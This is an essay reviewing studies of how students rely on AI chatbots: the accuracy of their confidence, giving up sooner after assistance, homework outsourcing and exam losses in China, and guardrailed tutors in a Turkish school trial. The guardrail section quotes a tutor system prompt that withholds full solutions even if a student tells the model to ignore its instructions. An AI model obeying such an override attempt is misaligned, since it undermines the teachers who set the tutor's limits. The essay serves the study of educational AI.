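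Students who simply consulted ChatGPT finished 7.7 points more confident than those who worked alone. On average, most of that extra confidence was justified, because they also got more problems right (72.4% against 65.8%). Both groups were slightly overconfident, with average confidence 3.7 points above accuracy in the ChatGPT group and 2.6 points above it in the unaided group.

ChatGPT gave wrong advice about a third of the time. On those problems, 62.4% of the second group's final answers matched the wrong recommendation, compared with 39.7% in the group that answered the reflection questions. Some students would have chosen the same wrong option without help, so 62.4% overstates how often ChatGPT misled them. The difference between the groups is still good evidence that the reflection questions helped, because students were randomly assigned and both groups received wrong advice about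 equally often. Many students could evidently judge the advice better than they did, and needed only to be prompted.

Ren also concludes that students underestimated how much they relied on ChatGPT, but the evidence for this is weaker. The paper's measure of awareness is based on a figure of 59% for how often students agreed with ChatGPT, but students who got 72.4% of problems right while following 62.4% of the wrong advice must have agreed with it on roughly 80% of problems.

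The experiment also ended with the final answers, so it doesn't show whether students misjudged what they had learned. An essay-writing experiment by Fan and colleagues comes closer to showing this. According to *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), students with AI help improved their essays more than the comparison groups did, but they gained no more knowledge and did less of their own planning and evaluating. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) calls this "metacognitive laziness". A student in that position could easily take the better essay as a sign of having learned more.

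### Asking a useful question and checking the reply

Students have to find the step where they went wrong before they can ask about it. Those who can't find it may paste in the problem and ask for the answer, which takes very little skill, because they don't know what else to ask.

Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Middle School Students’ Question-Asking and Answer-Evaluation Skills When Using ChatGPT*, watched 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 work on six science problems each, with unlimited use of ChatGPT for an hour. Each problem came on paper with a picture that held some of the necessary information, such as a drawing of rock layers in which the pupil had to identify the oldest fossils. Each sheet also suggested a question to put to ChatGPT. Half of the suggestions were good, and half left out something essential, as "What are the oldest fossils?" leaves out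 the drawing. Pupils rated each suggestion, used it or wrote their own question, and then rated every reply.

The researchers measured judgement with a sensitivity index called d′ (d-prime), which compares how often pupils approved of good items with how often they approved of bad ones:

d′ = z(share of good items approved) − z(share of bad items approved)

Here z converts a share into its position on a normal curve, and a d′ of 0 means that the pupil cannot tell good from bad. The average d′ was 0.19 for the suggested questions, about what a pupil would get by approving 54% of the good ones and 46% of the bad ones, and 0.07 for ChatGPT's replies. Neither average differed reliably from zero. After a reply that did not solve the problem, pupils rephrased their question or asked a follow-up only 8% of the time. In the end, they correctly explained 51% of the problems in their own words, although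 ChatGPT could answer all of them if asked well.

These pupils were clearly not good at using ChatGPT, but the test may make them look worse than they were. Some good and bad suggestions differed by only a few words. One bad suggestion asked what phenomenon "led to the Earth we know today", while the better version asked what created the five continents. Six problems also give only a rough estimate of each pupil's judgement. There was no group without ChatGPT, so the 51% isn't evidence that it helped or hindered. Pupils had an hour to finish all six problems, which gave even skilled ones a reason to accept the first reply that looked usable.

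Among older students, confusion and requests for solutions also went together. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) analysed 142,526 messages from 309 university students in the US to a tutor in a cybersecurity course. Only 3.5% of the messages asked directly for a solution. But at least one such request appeared in 25.8% of "reactive" conversations, which tended to start with a confused student and continue with pasted code and errors, compared with 11.8% of "proactive" conversations, which tended to start with a focused question.

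The overall rate may be low partly because the tutor was told to reply with guiding questions and had no solutions to give. The difference between conversation styles is a correlation, and a hard exercise could cause both the confusion and the request for an answer. Still, the difference is consistent with Packback's survey, in which 43% of short-cut users said they didn't know enough about the topic.

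### Giving up sooner after using the assistant

Getting answers may also make people less willing to work without them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in three randomised experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and analysed results from 1,058.

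In the first experiment, participants worked through 15 fraction problems such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. One group had GPT-5 in a side panel for the first 12 problems. The model already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The control group worked alone. The panel then disappeared, and both groups did the same three final problems without help. Participants knew that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. Everyone saw the correct solution after a wrong answer.

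Each problem had a "skip" button, which the researchers used to measure giving up. Wrong answers carried no penalty and payment did not depend on the score, so the researchers interpreted skipping as a choice not to try.

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the assistant group, which probably exaggerated the difference between the groups. The second experiment therefore screened everyone with three easy problems before the assistant appeared. It also gave the control group a panel of worked examples, which disappeared when the other group lost the assistant. The third experiment replaced fractions with reading questions in the style of the SAT, an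 American university entrance test. The assistant group had help with the first five questions but not the last three, and an answer given in under five seconds also counted as a skip.

The table shows results on the final three problems. The effects are in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of scores in a group.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct: assistant group / control | Effect | Skipped: assistant group / control | Effect |
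|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 SD | 20% / 11% | +0.27 SD |
| 2. Fractions, improved | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 SD | 10% / 7% | +0.10 SD |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 SD | 8% / 1% | +0.42 SD |

The fall in correct answers is the firmer result because it appeared in all three experiments, after a session of about 15 minutes that only partly involved the assistant. The evidence on persistence is more mixed. In the second experiment, which was the largest and fixed the flaw of the first, the difference in skipping was small and could have been due to chance. The reading experiment found a clear difference, but with far fewer people.

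Skipping also depends on more than motivation. Someone who has copied 12 answers has had less practice, so they find the last three problems harder and are more tempted to skip them. One of the three final fraction problems also repeated an earlier one, which the control group had already had to work out for themselves.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the assistant group how they had used it. Most (61%) said mainly to get answers, 27% said for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. On the final problems, those who asked for answers got 65% right and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints got 76% right and skipped 5%, close to the control group's 77% and 7%. The groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but no experiment assigned people to ask for hints or for answers.

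People chose how to use the assistant, so comparing those who asked for hints with those who asked for answers doesn't show that hints are harmless and answers are not. Liu and colleagues accept that it doesn't establish a cause. The people who chose not to use the assistant got 89% right, 12 points more than the control group, even though both groups had worked without AI. Most of that gap must come from the sort of people who decline an assistant, and a similar difference could separate people who ask for hints from people who ask for answers.

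The participants were paid volunteers, and most had presumably learned fractions years earlier. With no grade at stake and a fixed fee, skipping a tedious problem was a sensible way to finish sooner. Students have more reason to persist when an exam is coming, though they also face newer and harder material. The fall in unassisted performance probably carries over to students, since the Turkish field experiment found a similar fall among high-school students. The fall in persistence still needs to be tested on real coursework.

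It is also unclear whether getting answers leads people to ask for more of them. Liu and colleagues suggest it might, because instant replies change people's sense of how long a task should take, and because people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. They didn't test either explanation, and they couldn't see what participants would have asked the assistant next because they took it away.

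Having help available can also make students more willing to start a problem. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, interviewed 19 students who had used an AI tutor in an American university course on discrete mathematics. One said the tutor made them feel "less hopeless" about starting a problem, and 12 said it helped them engage more deeply with the course. Five worried about relying on it, including one who had begun to forget things because they were so easy to look up.

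### Which students rely most

Some of the best evidence on confidence comes from the same course. Its tutor combined a chatbot, which was told to guide students but would give the answer if they insisted, with a proof reviewer, which commented on students' own proofs. For 148 students, the researchers compared self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at a particular kind of task, with tutor use and exam scores.

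Chen and colleagues found that students with lower self-efficacy and lower marks in the previous exam used the chatbot more. Students who used it more also scored lower in the third midterm exam. This link nearly halved when the researchers accounted for self-efficacy, homework and earlier exams, so much of it came from weaker students using the chatbot more. The rest could be an effect of the chatbot or of difficulties that earlier marks didn't capture, and the researchers say they cannot tell which.

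Use of the proof reviewer had no such link with the midterm. Before the final exam, students with low self-efficacy used it more, and heavier use went with better scores. This suggests that low confidence doesn't always lead to harmful reliance. The reviewer could only comment on work a student had already done, so unconfident students who used it a lot were also practising a lot. Students were randomly assigned to get the tutor earlier or later, but these findings depend on how much they chose to use the tools.

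Other studies did not find that weak or unconfident students rely most. Ren found no reliable link between academic self-efficacy and accepting wrong advice. In the web-programming study by Jin and colleagues, students who already knew the material were no less passive. Heavy StudyChat users did no worse in their first exam than light users. The French pupils were no better at judging ChatGPT's replies when they felt sure of the subject, though Abdelghani and colleagues asked how confident pupils were but did not test their knowledge. Heavy use, passive use and accepting errors are different behaviours, and different students may be prone to each. The students who rely most also do not necessarily lose most, since in China the later losses were larger among high achievers.

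Experience with AI does little to protect students from over-reliance and may increase it. Among Ren's students, those who had used AI more accepted more wrong advice, while those who rated their AI literacy higher accepted less. Abdelghani and colleagues' study of French pupils seems to contradict the second finding, because pupils who reported more knowledge of ChatGPT were worse at judging both questions and replies (a correlation of about −0.30 in each case). But their scale combined knowing ChatGPT's limits with having used it before and feeling more confident about schoolwork because of it, whereas Ren's literacy scale specifically covered evaluating output and spotting unsupported claims. The results are consistent if familiarity makes students more trusting and skill at checking makes them less so. In the French study, pupils who reported better metacognitive habits, such as checking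 what they had retained after homework, were better at recognising a good question.

The evidence on motivation conflicts more directly. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* argues that handing over planning and checking weakens students' sense of control, and with it their interest in the work. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), a survey of humanities and social science students, 65% said AI had made them more motivated to learn, 22% noticed almost no change and 13% felt less motivated. Students may well feel more eager to start an easier assignment without becoming more interested in its subject. It is also unclear whether using AI lowers interest or low interest leads students to use AI, since 42% of Packback's short-cut users said they took the short cut because the topic didn't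 interest them.

Some students rely on assistants because the same assignment takes them more work. *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that non-native English speakers were among the regular users in a survey of more than 6,000 students at British universities. An essay that takes a native speaker one evening may take them two, and an assistant can remove much of the difference without necessarily doing the thinking. Of the students who used AI in their studies, 67% said they would not use it on an assessment if told not to. Among habitual users, 5.2% admitted using it most or all of the time even when they knew it was forbidden.

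## What copied answers do to later work without the assistant

Any harm to learning from copying an assistant's answers appears later, in exams taken without the assistant, and most experiments end too soon to measure it. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used school records to follow 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, aged roughly 12 to 18, over 30 months in one county in central China.

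In June 2025, the local education bureau surveyed about 90% of the county's secondary students on when they had first used generative AI. Hardly any had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by the time of the survey, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. The bureau also supplied marks from monthly closed-book exams and from the entrance exams for high school (the Zhongkao) and university (the Gaokao), which students sat in their final years. Students received and submitted weekly homework on a digital platform that logged how long each assignment took. Homework scores therefore reflect assisted performance for students who used AI, while exam scores measure what all students could do unassisted.

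### Comparing changes instead of scores

Students who take up AI may differ from those who don't, so a simple comparison of their exam scores would prove little. Strömberg and colleagues compared how much the scores changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Imagine that students who start using a chatbot in October averaged 100 points in September and average 84 the following April. Students who never use one go from 100 to 98, because the April exam is slightly harder. The users would presumably have lost those 2 points anyway, so the method subtracts them:

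estimated effect = (84 − 100) − (98 − 100) = −14 points

Students in the county started using AI in different months. The researchers made this comparison separately for each starting month and then averaged the results, so one hard exam or disrupted term could not easily produce the effect. The method works only if users' scores would have moved in parallel with non-users' scores without AI. Nobody can observe that directly, but the two groups' exam scores moved together before the users started and differed by only about 0.2%.

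### Better homework, worse exams

After students started using AI, their homework scores rose and their exam scores fell. The table shows these changes once fully developed, with scores as percentages of the average among students not yet using AI.

| Measure | Change | Time since first use |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +18% | 6–10 months |
| Time per homework assignment | from 64 to 45 minutes | 6–10 months |
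| Monthly exams | −20% | 6–10 months |
| High-school entrance exam | −24% | 2 years or more |
| University entrance exam | −18% | 2 years or more |

If the average mark is 75 out of 100, a 20% fall is 15 marks. The monthly exam losses grew for about six months and then levelled off. Strömberg and colleagues think students needed that time to learn how to hand their homework over to AI, while the gaps in their knowledge built up. Losses on the entrance exams grew more slowly because those exams cover several years of material, including topics students had learned before they used AI.

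The figures of 24% and 18% describe only the few users who had started by about mid-2023. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026), a widely read essay by a critic of AI in schools, wrongly presents them as falls in overall student performance. Most users had started recently, and the average loss across all users was 7% in each entrance exam. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered average monthly exam scores across the county by 9.9% by June 2025.

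Losses in the monthly exams grew with reported AI use, from 5% among students who reported up to an hour a week to 30% among those who reported five hours or more. This pattern would appear if AI caused the losses, but also if students who were already falling behind turned to AI more often.

The losses were largest in social sciences such as politics and geography (27%), followed by science and mathematics (22%), English (17%) and Chinese (9%). Most experiments have tested mathematics, programming or foreign languages, so they may not cover the subjects in which students lose most. Younger students lost more than older ones (24% against 17%), and students in the top third in earlier exams lost more than those in the bottom third (24% against 16%). Perhaps the strongest students had been learning the most from their homework, so they lost more by skipping it.

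Schools could easily have overlooked even a loss this large. Few students used AI before autumn 2024, and the researchers estimate that the county average had fallen by only 3.4% by June 2024. Each teacher usually saw marks in one subject, where even non-users show a fall this large in about 4% of monthly records. Students and their parents saw all the exam results, but they also saw homework marks rise.

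The loss among students who had been using AI for five months shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025. It also shrank within one fixed group of early users, so the change doesn't just reflect different students taking up AI. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers are adapting, though they have no direct evidence of how.

### Telling who outsourced their homework

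Strömberg and colleagues could not read students' chats, so they inferred homework outsourcing from the time an assignment took. Students who did not use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes. The researchers therefore counted AI users who finished in under 50 minutes as outsourcing, and those who finished in under 45 as outsourcing fully. By this measure, 58% of users outsourced and 34% did so fully. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% outsourced and 50% did so fully.

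The scores fit this interpretation. Fast users' homework was about as accurate as chatbots are on similar questions, but they did very poorly in exams. Students who didn't use AI tended to do better in exams if they had higher homework scores, but among AI users with above-average homework scores, higher homework scores went with lower exam scores.

Finishing faster than the cut-off doesn't prove that a particular student copied. Surprisingly few non-users finished quickly, given that students could copy from classmates long before they had chatbots. But the lack of very fast non-users suggests that not many students hid their AI use in the survey.

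Some of the public discussion has overstated how common outsourcing was. An earlier version of Riley's essay, *the 50 percent problem*, puts half of all students in the full-outsourcing group. The figure applies only to students who had used AI for more than five months, and they can't have been more than 40% of all students. Riley corrected this in the later version.

AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment scored about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time. These users had been roughly average students beforehand, and they probably did use AI for the homework, since they scored higher on it than the non-users. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that AI reduced the time most users spent learning, but not how much they learned in a given time.

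The Economist took this as a sign that AI can make study more productive for those who use it intelligently. Riley objects in *the 50 percent problem* that these users did no better in exams than non-users, and that comparing students with equal homework times leaves out the main way AI did harm. He is right on both points. One of the paper's graphs shows a few slow, hard-working users ahead of everyone else, but Strömberg told him by email that only 20 users ever spent 75 minutes on their homework, and each did so in only one month.

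The comparison is also weak because it sorts students by what they did after they started using AI. A student who still spends an hour on homework with a chatbot open may have stricter parents or care more about the subject, and earlier exam scores would not necessarily reflect either. Many of these students had also only just started using AI. Across all the data, 42% of users had normal homework times, but only 19% did after five months, so some of the slower users' exam scores may not have had time to fall. The researchers warn against treating the link between homework time and exam scores as causal. Making every student spend an hour on homework might therefore do little for those who don't know how to learn with a chatbot.

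### How far to trust the size of the loss

Students had to recall when they started using AI, in some cases more than two years later. Teachers asked them to check the registration dates in their apps, but nobody knows how many did. Strömberg and colleagues argue that if students had reported dates that were too late, their scores would have begun to fall before the reported start, which did not happen. If the dates were too early, the effect would only seem to take longer to begin than it did.

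This reply is weaker for the earliest users. Some students said they had started in September or October 2022, but ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022 and Doubao in August 2023. A few may have used older programs, but others probably got the date wrong. This group's exam scores were already down by about 25% in early 2023, when capable chatbots were still hard to get in China, so something other than AI may have lowered their marks. That casts doubt on the finding that the loss has shrunk, and perhaps on the two-year entrance exam figures, but much less on the results for the majority who started later.

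The students also chose when to start using AI. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls the study careful and rigorous but points out that something else may have both led students to use AI and lowered their marks. In parts of China, for example, many parents leave to work in other regions, and the children they leave behind often do much worse at school. These children might also turn to a chatbot for help with homework.

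Strömberg and colleagues reply that such shocks would also affect non-users, yet only five students in their sample lost more than 20% over six months while not using AI. Demombynes accepts that shocks could not explain the whole result and probably explain little of it, though the true effect could be somewhat smaller. The reply is persuasive, but five is remarkably few among thousands of teenagers, some of whom must have fallen ill or lost interest in school. An independent check of the exam records would be worthwhile.

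The researchers also tested whether AI users had changed conditions for everyone else, since falling marks might have led teachers to set easier exams. On county-wide exams, in which all schools used the same papers, users still lost about 23%. Non-users' scores did not depend on how many of their classmates used AI.

The size of the 20% fall, 1.4 standard deviations (SD), is the hardest thing to accept. A fall that large would take an average student in a class of 50 to about fourth from the bottom if nobody else's score changed. By comparison, a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria, which Demombynes cites on the World Bank blog, found a gain of 0.31 SD.

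Part of the explanation is that Strömberg and colleagues averaged each student's marks over seven to nine subjects. Strong and weak subjects partly cancel out in an average, so students' averages differ less than their marks in one subject, and the same fall in marks comes to more standard deviations. The fall in mathematics alone was 0.84 SD, which is still large enough to move an average student into roughly the bottom fifth of the class.

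The fall in exam scores also looks too large to be explained by the time saved. Users spent two to three fewer hours a week on homework, only 5% to 6% of their total study time. The researchers suggest that students learn more per hour from practice questions than from most other study, that students who skip homework get less out of lessons, and that anyone who copies the weekend assignments probably copies other work. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers can't confirm them with their data.

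Copying probably lowered the Chinese students' exam scores. In the Turkish field experiment, students randomly assigned the unrestricted assistant scored 17% lower on the later exam. The size of the Chinese loss is less certain, and it may not be the same in schools elsewhere. Percentages of an average mark also depend on how hard the exam is, so the similarity between the 17% and 20% losses is weaker support than it may seem.

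### Trials of chatbots against search engines

Randomised trials avoid the bias that arises when students choose whether to use AI, though most last only about an hour. A useful trial compares a chatbot with a search engine, because a student without a chatbot would normally look things up. Li, Liu and Ye published one in January 2026. According to *The Answer Machine*, a review of their work, students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher during practice than those limited to a search engine. Students earned these scores with assistance, so the higher scores could accompany either more or less learning.

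Two other studies tested people afterwards. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), participants who studied a topic with ChatGPT scored somewhat lower on a knowledge test than those who used Google, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The reported p-value of 0.069 matches a one-sided test, which is used to detect a difference in only one direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.14. On one question, 57% of the ChatGPT group and 95% of the Google group answered correctly. Copying need not be the reason, since participants wrote in their diaries that ChatGPT had suggested mainly meat as a source of protein, and they may have seen a narrower range of information.

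*Search or Chat?* (2026) studied 194 people and found no significant difference between chatbot users and search engine users in how well they reasoned about debated topics afterward. The chatbot users spent longer with their tool. Participants were learning informally, with no homework to hand in, which removes much of the temptation to take an answer and stop there.

### Programmers learning a new library

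A trial from Anthropic did find a loss. Shen and Tamkin had programmers learn an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code) with or without an AI assistant. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, report that the programmers who used AI scored substantially worse in a later test without it. Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

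How the programmers used the assistant seems to have mattered. Those who asked it to explain the code it had written did better than those who had it do the whole task and those who repeatedly asked it to fix errors.

The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the better or more interested ones may have asked for more explanations. In *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, a critical blog post about the trial, jenniferplusplus finds these differences among the AI users interesting and wishes Shen and Tamkin had explored them further.

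### A trial in which students learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result in their own experiment. In spring 2025, they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Those students had a ChatGPT account open on their screen, and about two-thirds used it. The others had Google, Wikipedia and the library website.

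Everyone then took a five-question test without help. The students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher than the control group's 56.3%. About a week later, 205 of the 211 students came back for a ten-question test and a second essay, again without help. They had not known there would be more tests. The group that had been allowed AI still scored 3.9 points (0.21 SD) higher than the control group's 50.0%.

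These differences are small, about a third of a question on the first test and 0.4 of a question on the second. The second gain just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). Graders also rated the second essays 0.24 standard deviations higher for students who had been allowed AI the week before, an estimate that is about as uncertain. All of these results are in the same direction, so a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

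Cheating may have inflated the first result. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the later test is more reliable on this point, though its result is uncertain.

In the July 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes reported an immediate gain of 0.27 SD and said that about 76% of the gain in percentage points remained a week later. In the October revision, they reported that 54% remained. The main conclusion still holds, but the estimate of how well the knowledge lasted depends on choices in the analysis.

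To see whether the kind of use mattered, a research assistant read the chats of the students who had used ChatGPT. Of these students, 61% had worked with ChatGPT, mainly by asking for explanations, 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. Students who had ChatGPT do the work submitted much better essays than the control group in the first session (1.50 SD), but slightly worse ones a week later, when they wrote unaided (−0.14 SD). Students who worked with ChatGPT did 0.24 SD better than the control group in the later test.

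This matches the pattern among the Anthropic programmers, but 9% of the users is only six or seven students. In July, Contractor and Reyes had put 32% of users in the group that let AI do the work, so the result also depends on how researchers classify the chats. The students who did both scored highest on the first test, 0.58 SD above the control group. Letting the assistant write part of an essay evidently did not stop them from learning about the topic.

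Students who had not been allowed to use AI overestimated how much it would help them. After the second test, the control group guessed that AI would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual gain. The AI group guessed 3.0 points, which was close to the actual gain.

The Middlebury result is in line with other trials. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other randomised studies that tested people without AI after they had learned with it, and found an average gain of 0.19 SD. But many of those studies used assistants that researchers had designed to teach, so the average is weak evidence about students who ask an ordinary chatbot for answers.

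A review by Wang and Fan that reported an even larger average gain has been retracted (Plagiarism Today, *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted*, 2026). It combined 51 studies of ChatGPT and reported a gain of 0.867, on a scale much like standard deviations. Strömberg, Lei and Wu still cite it in their June paper.

### Why the results differ

The most convincing explanation for the difference between the Middlebury and Chinese results is time. At Middlebury, both groups had the same 35 minutes and used nearly all of it. Students who were allowed AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. In China, students could use AI to finish early, and their homework time fell by almost a third. The Middlebury students most resemble the Chinese users who still spent a normal amount of time on homework and lost little. Contractor and Reyes caution that their results don't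 mean widespread use of AI will raise learning, because students outside a laboratory can use it to save time.

The students at Middlebury and in China also asked for different things. More than half of the Middlebury students allowed to use AI asked ChatGPT to explain something, and 29% had it draft text. In China, most of the experienced users appear to have had AI do their homework. The same contrast appears within other studies. In the persistence experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who asked for hints did better alone afterward than those who asked for answers. In another trial, cited by Contractor and Reyes, students who copied and pasted heavily scored below the control group's average. In all these comparisons, though, people chose how to use the assistant.

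Whether the material is new could also matter. Students who have never heard of carbon capture need information before they can do anything else, and a chatbot is good at supplying it. Homework on equations like 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 usually comes after the teacher has explained the method, so its value lies mostly in doing the steps, and a student who has a chatbot do them gains very little.

But the programmers in Anthropic's trial were also learning something new, and they learned less with AI. Perhaps the result depends on whether the test requires the skill that the assistant exercised for the student. Someone can learn facts about gene editing from an essay the assistant partly wrote, as long as they read it. Reading finished code is probably a worse way to learn to use a library.

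The students at Middlebury and in China also had different reasons to learn. The Middlebury essay did not count towards a course grade. Students earned lottery tickets for correct test answers as well as for good essays, and they knew a test was coming within the hour. In China, teachers marked the homework, and the next exam could be weeks away.

Contractor and Reyes describe the difference with a simple economic model. Before AI, even students who cared only about their mark had to read and write to earn it, and they learned something by doing so. Once an assistant can write a good enough essay, effort no longer improves the mark, so only students who value the knowledge have a reason to keep working. The model seems right as a description of homework, but the experiment did not vary the rewards, so it can't show how much rewards matter.

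Length of use is the least certain of these explanations. In China, the loss was small in the first month and took about six months to develop, as more users began to outsource their work. A 35-minute session could be too short to reveal such a gradual change. But the Turkish students and the people in the persistence experiments did worse without AI after a single session, so harm does not require months of use. More than 80% of students at Middlebury already used AI, so the students studied there were not beginners who didn't yet know that ChatGPT could write essays.

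## Assistants that give hints instead of answers

If students learn less when an assistant gives them solutions, the obvious remedy is to stop it from doing so. Developers mostly try to do this through the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the student's first message and that the student does not see. An instruction or interface rule meant to prevent the assistant from giving full solutions is called a guardrail. The Turkish field experiment is an unusually informative test of a guardrail because it compared an assistant with a guardrail, an assistant without one, and no assistant.

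Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran the experiment in autumn 2023 at a large high school, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes across grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and sat an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem tested much the same idea as one of the practice problems. Marks for both the practice problems and the exam counted towards students' grades, and the researchers hired independent graders.

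Each class kept the same kind of help in all four practice periods. Control classes had their textbooks and notes. GPT Base classes also had laptops with a chat program that worked much like ChatGPT and ran on GPT-4. GPT Tutor classes had the same program and model with a different system prompt. The main analysis leaves out honours classes. The school places students in all other classes at random, so the three groups should have been alike at the start. A teacher and a staff member watched each session to stop students opening other websites, whereas at home a student who disliked GPT Tutor could have switched to another chatbot.

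### One problem under two prompts

One grade 11 problem asked for the equation of the line that passes through A(−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base's four-sentence prompt for it told the model that it was ChatGPT, that its goal was to tutor a student through the problem, and that it should "follow the student's instructions carefully", and then gave the problem. So a student who asked for the answer would normally get it.

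GPT Tutor's far longer prompt told the model to ask what the student had done so far and to give no help until the student showed that work. The model should then reveal as little as possible, and more only if the student still struggled. A hint could include the next step but never the full solution, even if the student told the model to ignore its instructions. If the student proposed an answer, the model had to say whether it was right. If the student reached the right answer without guidance, the model had to ask for an explanation.

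The prompt also contained the teachers' solution:

1. The slope of the original line is 2/3.
2. Parallel lines have equal slopes, so the new line's slope is also 2/3.
3. Through (−2, 3), that gives y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2).
4. This simplifies to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0.

Teachers' notes on likely mistakes followed. For example, if a student said the slope was 2, the model was to warn that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope directly. If a student got as far as 2x − 3y + c = 0, the model was to confirm this and ask the student to find c.

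### Better practice marks and worse exam marks

The preprint of the study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Control students averaged 0.284 in practice. GPT Base raised practice scores by 0.137 and GPT Tutor by 0.361, and dividing each by 0.284 gives the headline gains of 48% and 127%. In the exam, control students averaged 0.321. GPT Base lowered exam scores by 0.054, or 17%, and GPT Tutor by 0.004, or about 1%. The abstract of the published version repeats the 48%, the 127% and the 17%. In marks out of 100, the results look like this:

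| | Control | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with the assistant | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without it | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

The problems were hard and average marks were low, which makes the percentages look dramatic. The 17% loss is 5.4 marks out of 100, or about 0.2 SD. That is the same size as the loss in the larger of the two fractions experiments by Liu and colleagues, and much smaller than the fall in mathematics among AI users in China. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 30%. A simple comparison of the groups' averages, which the researchers had registered in advance, gives a loss of 3.5 marks, or 11%. The 17% figure adjusts for students' earlier grades, their teachers and the graders. Every version of the analysis the researchers report shows a loss, so the evidence that there was a loss is stronger than the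 evidence for its size.

In a short survey after each exam, the GPT Base group rated their own learning and exam performance about as highly as the control group did, even though they scored lower. The GPT Tutor group rated their exam performance higher than the control group rated theirs, although the two groups' marks were the same. Both assistants also narrowed the spread of marks within a class during practice, but this did not last into the exam.

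### How the researchers traced the loss to copying

GPT Base could have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods or by letting them skip the work. Bastani and colleagues used the chat messages and the model's mistakes to distinguish between these explanations.

The most common first message students sent GPT Base about a problem was "What is the answer?" or a close variant, which made up 31% of first messages. In the first session, pasting in the question text was more common (38% against 29%), but GPT Base generally responded to that with a solution too. Together, these two kinds of message made up between about half and two-thirds of first messages in each of the four sessions.

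Students changed how they used GPT Tutor over the weeks. At first, 31% of their opening messages were pasted questions. By the fourth session, that had fallen to 13%, and the most common opening was an attempted answer, at 24%. Another 22% were a stock request for help that the researchers label a template, so the wording may have come from the program. Some attempted answers may also have been guesses, since students could use GPT Tutor to check whether they were right, a loophole that older tutoring software shared. Still, students sent more messages per problem to GPT Tutor than to GPT Base, and spent about two minutes longer per session with it than the 15.5-minute average for GPT Base.

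To test whether wrong methods caused the harm, the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. Only 51% of its replies were correct; 42% used a wrong method and 8% contained an arithmetic error. It made mistakes far more often on some problems than on others, which allowed the researchers to compare them.

The errors clearly showed up in students' practice work. The estimates imply that students using GPT Base would score about 36 marks out of 100 higher than the control group on a practice problem it always solved, and about 9 marks lower on one where it always used a wrong method. Students seem to have written down the wrong solutions without absorbing them, since there was no reliable sign that they did especially badly on the matching exam problems.

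Arithmetic slips support the same conclusion less clearly. Someone who reads a solution closely should catch a slip more easily than a flawed method, yet slips lowered practice marks at least as much. Slips were rare, though, so this estimate is rough. There was also weak evidence, significant only at the 10% level, that slips carried over to the exam. None of these comparisons tracks individual students from a copied answer to a failed exam problem. Copying best explains the overall pattern, but the experiment did not assign any students to copy.

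### What else separated the two assistants

GPT Tutor was given the correct solutions and the teachers' notes as well as being told not to give answers, so its results are partly due to the teachers' work and not only to the hints.

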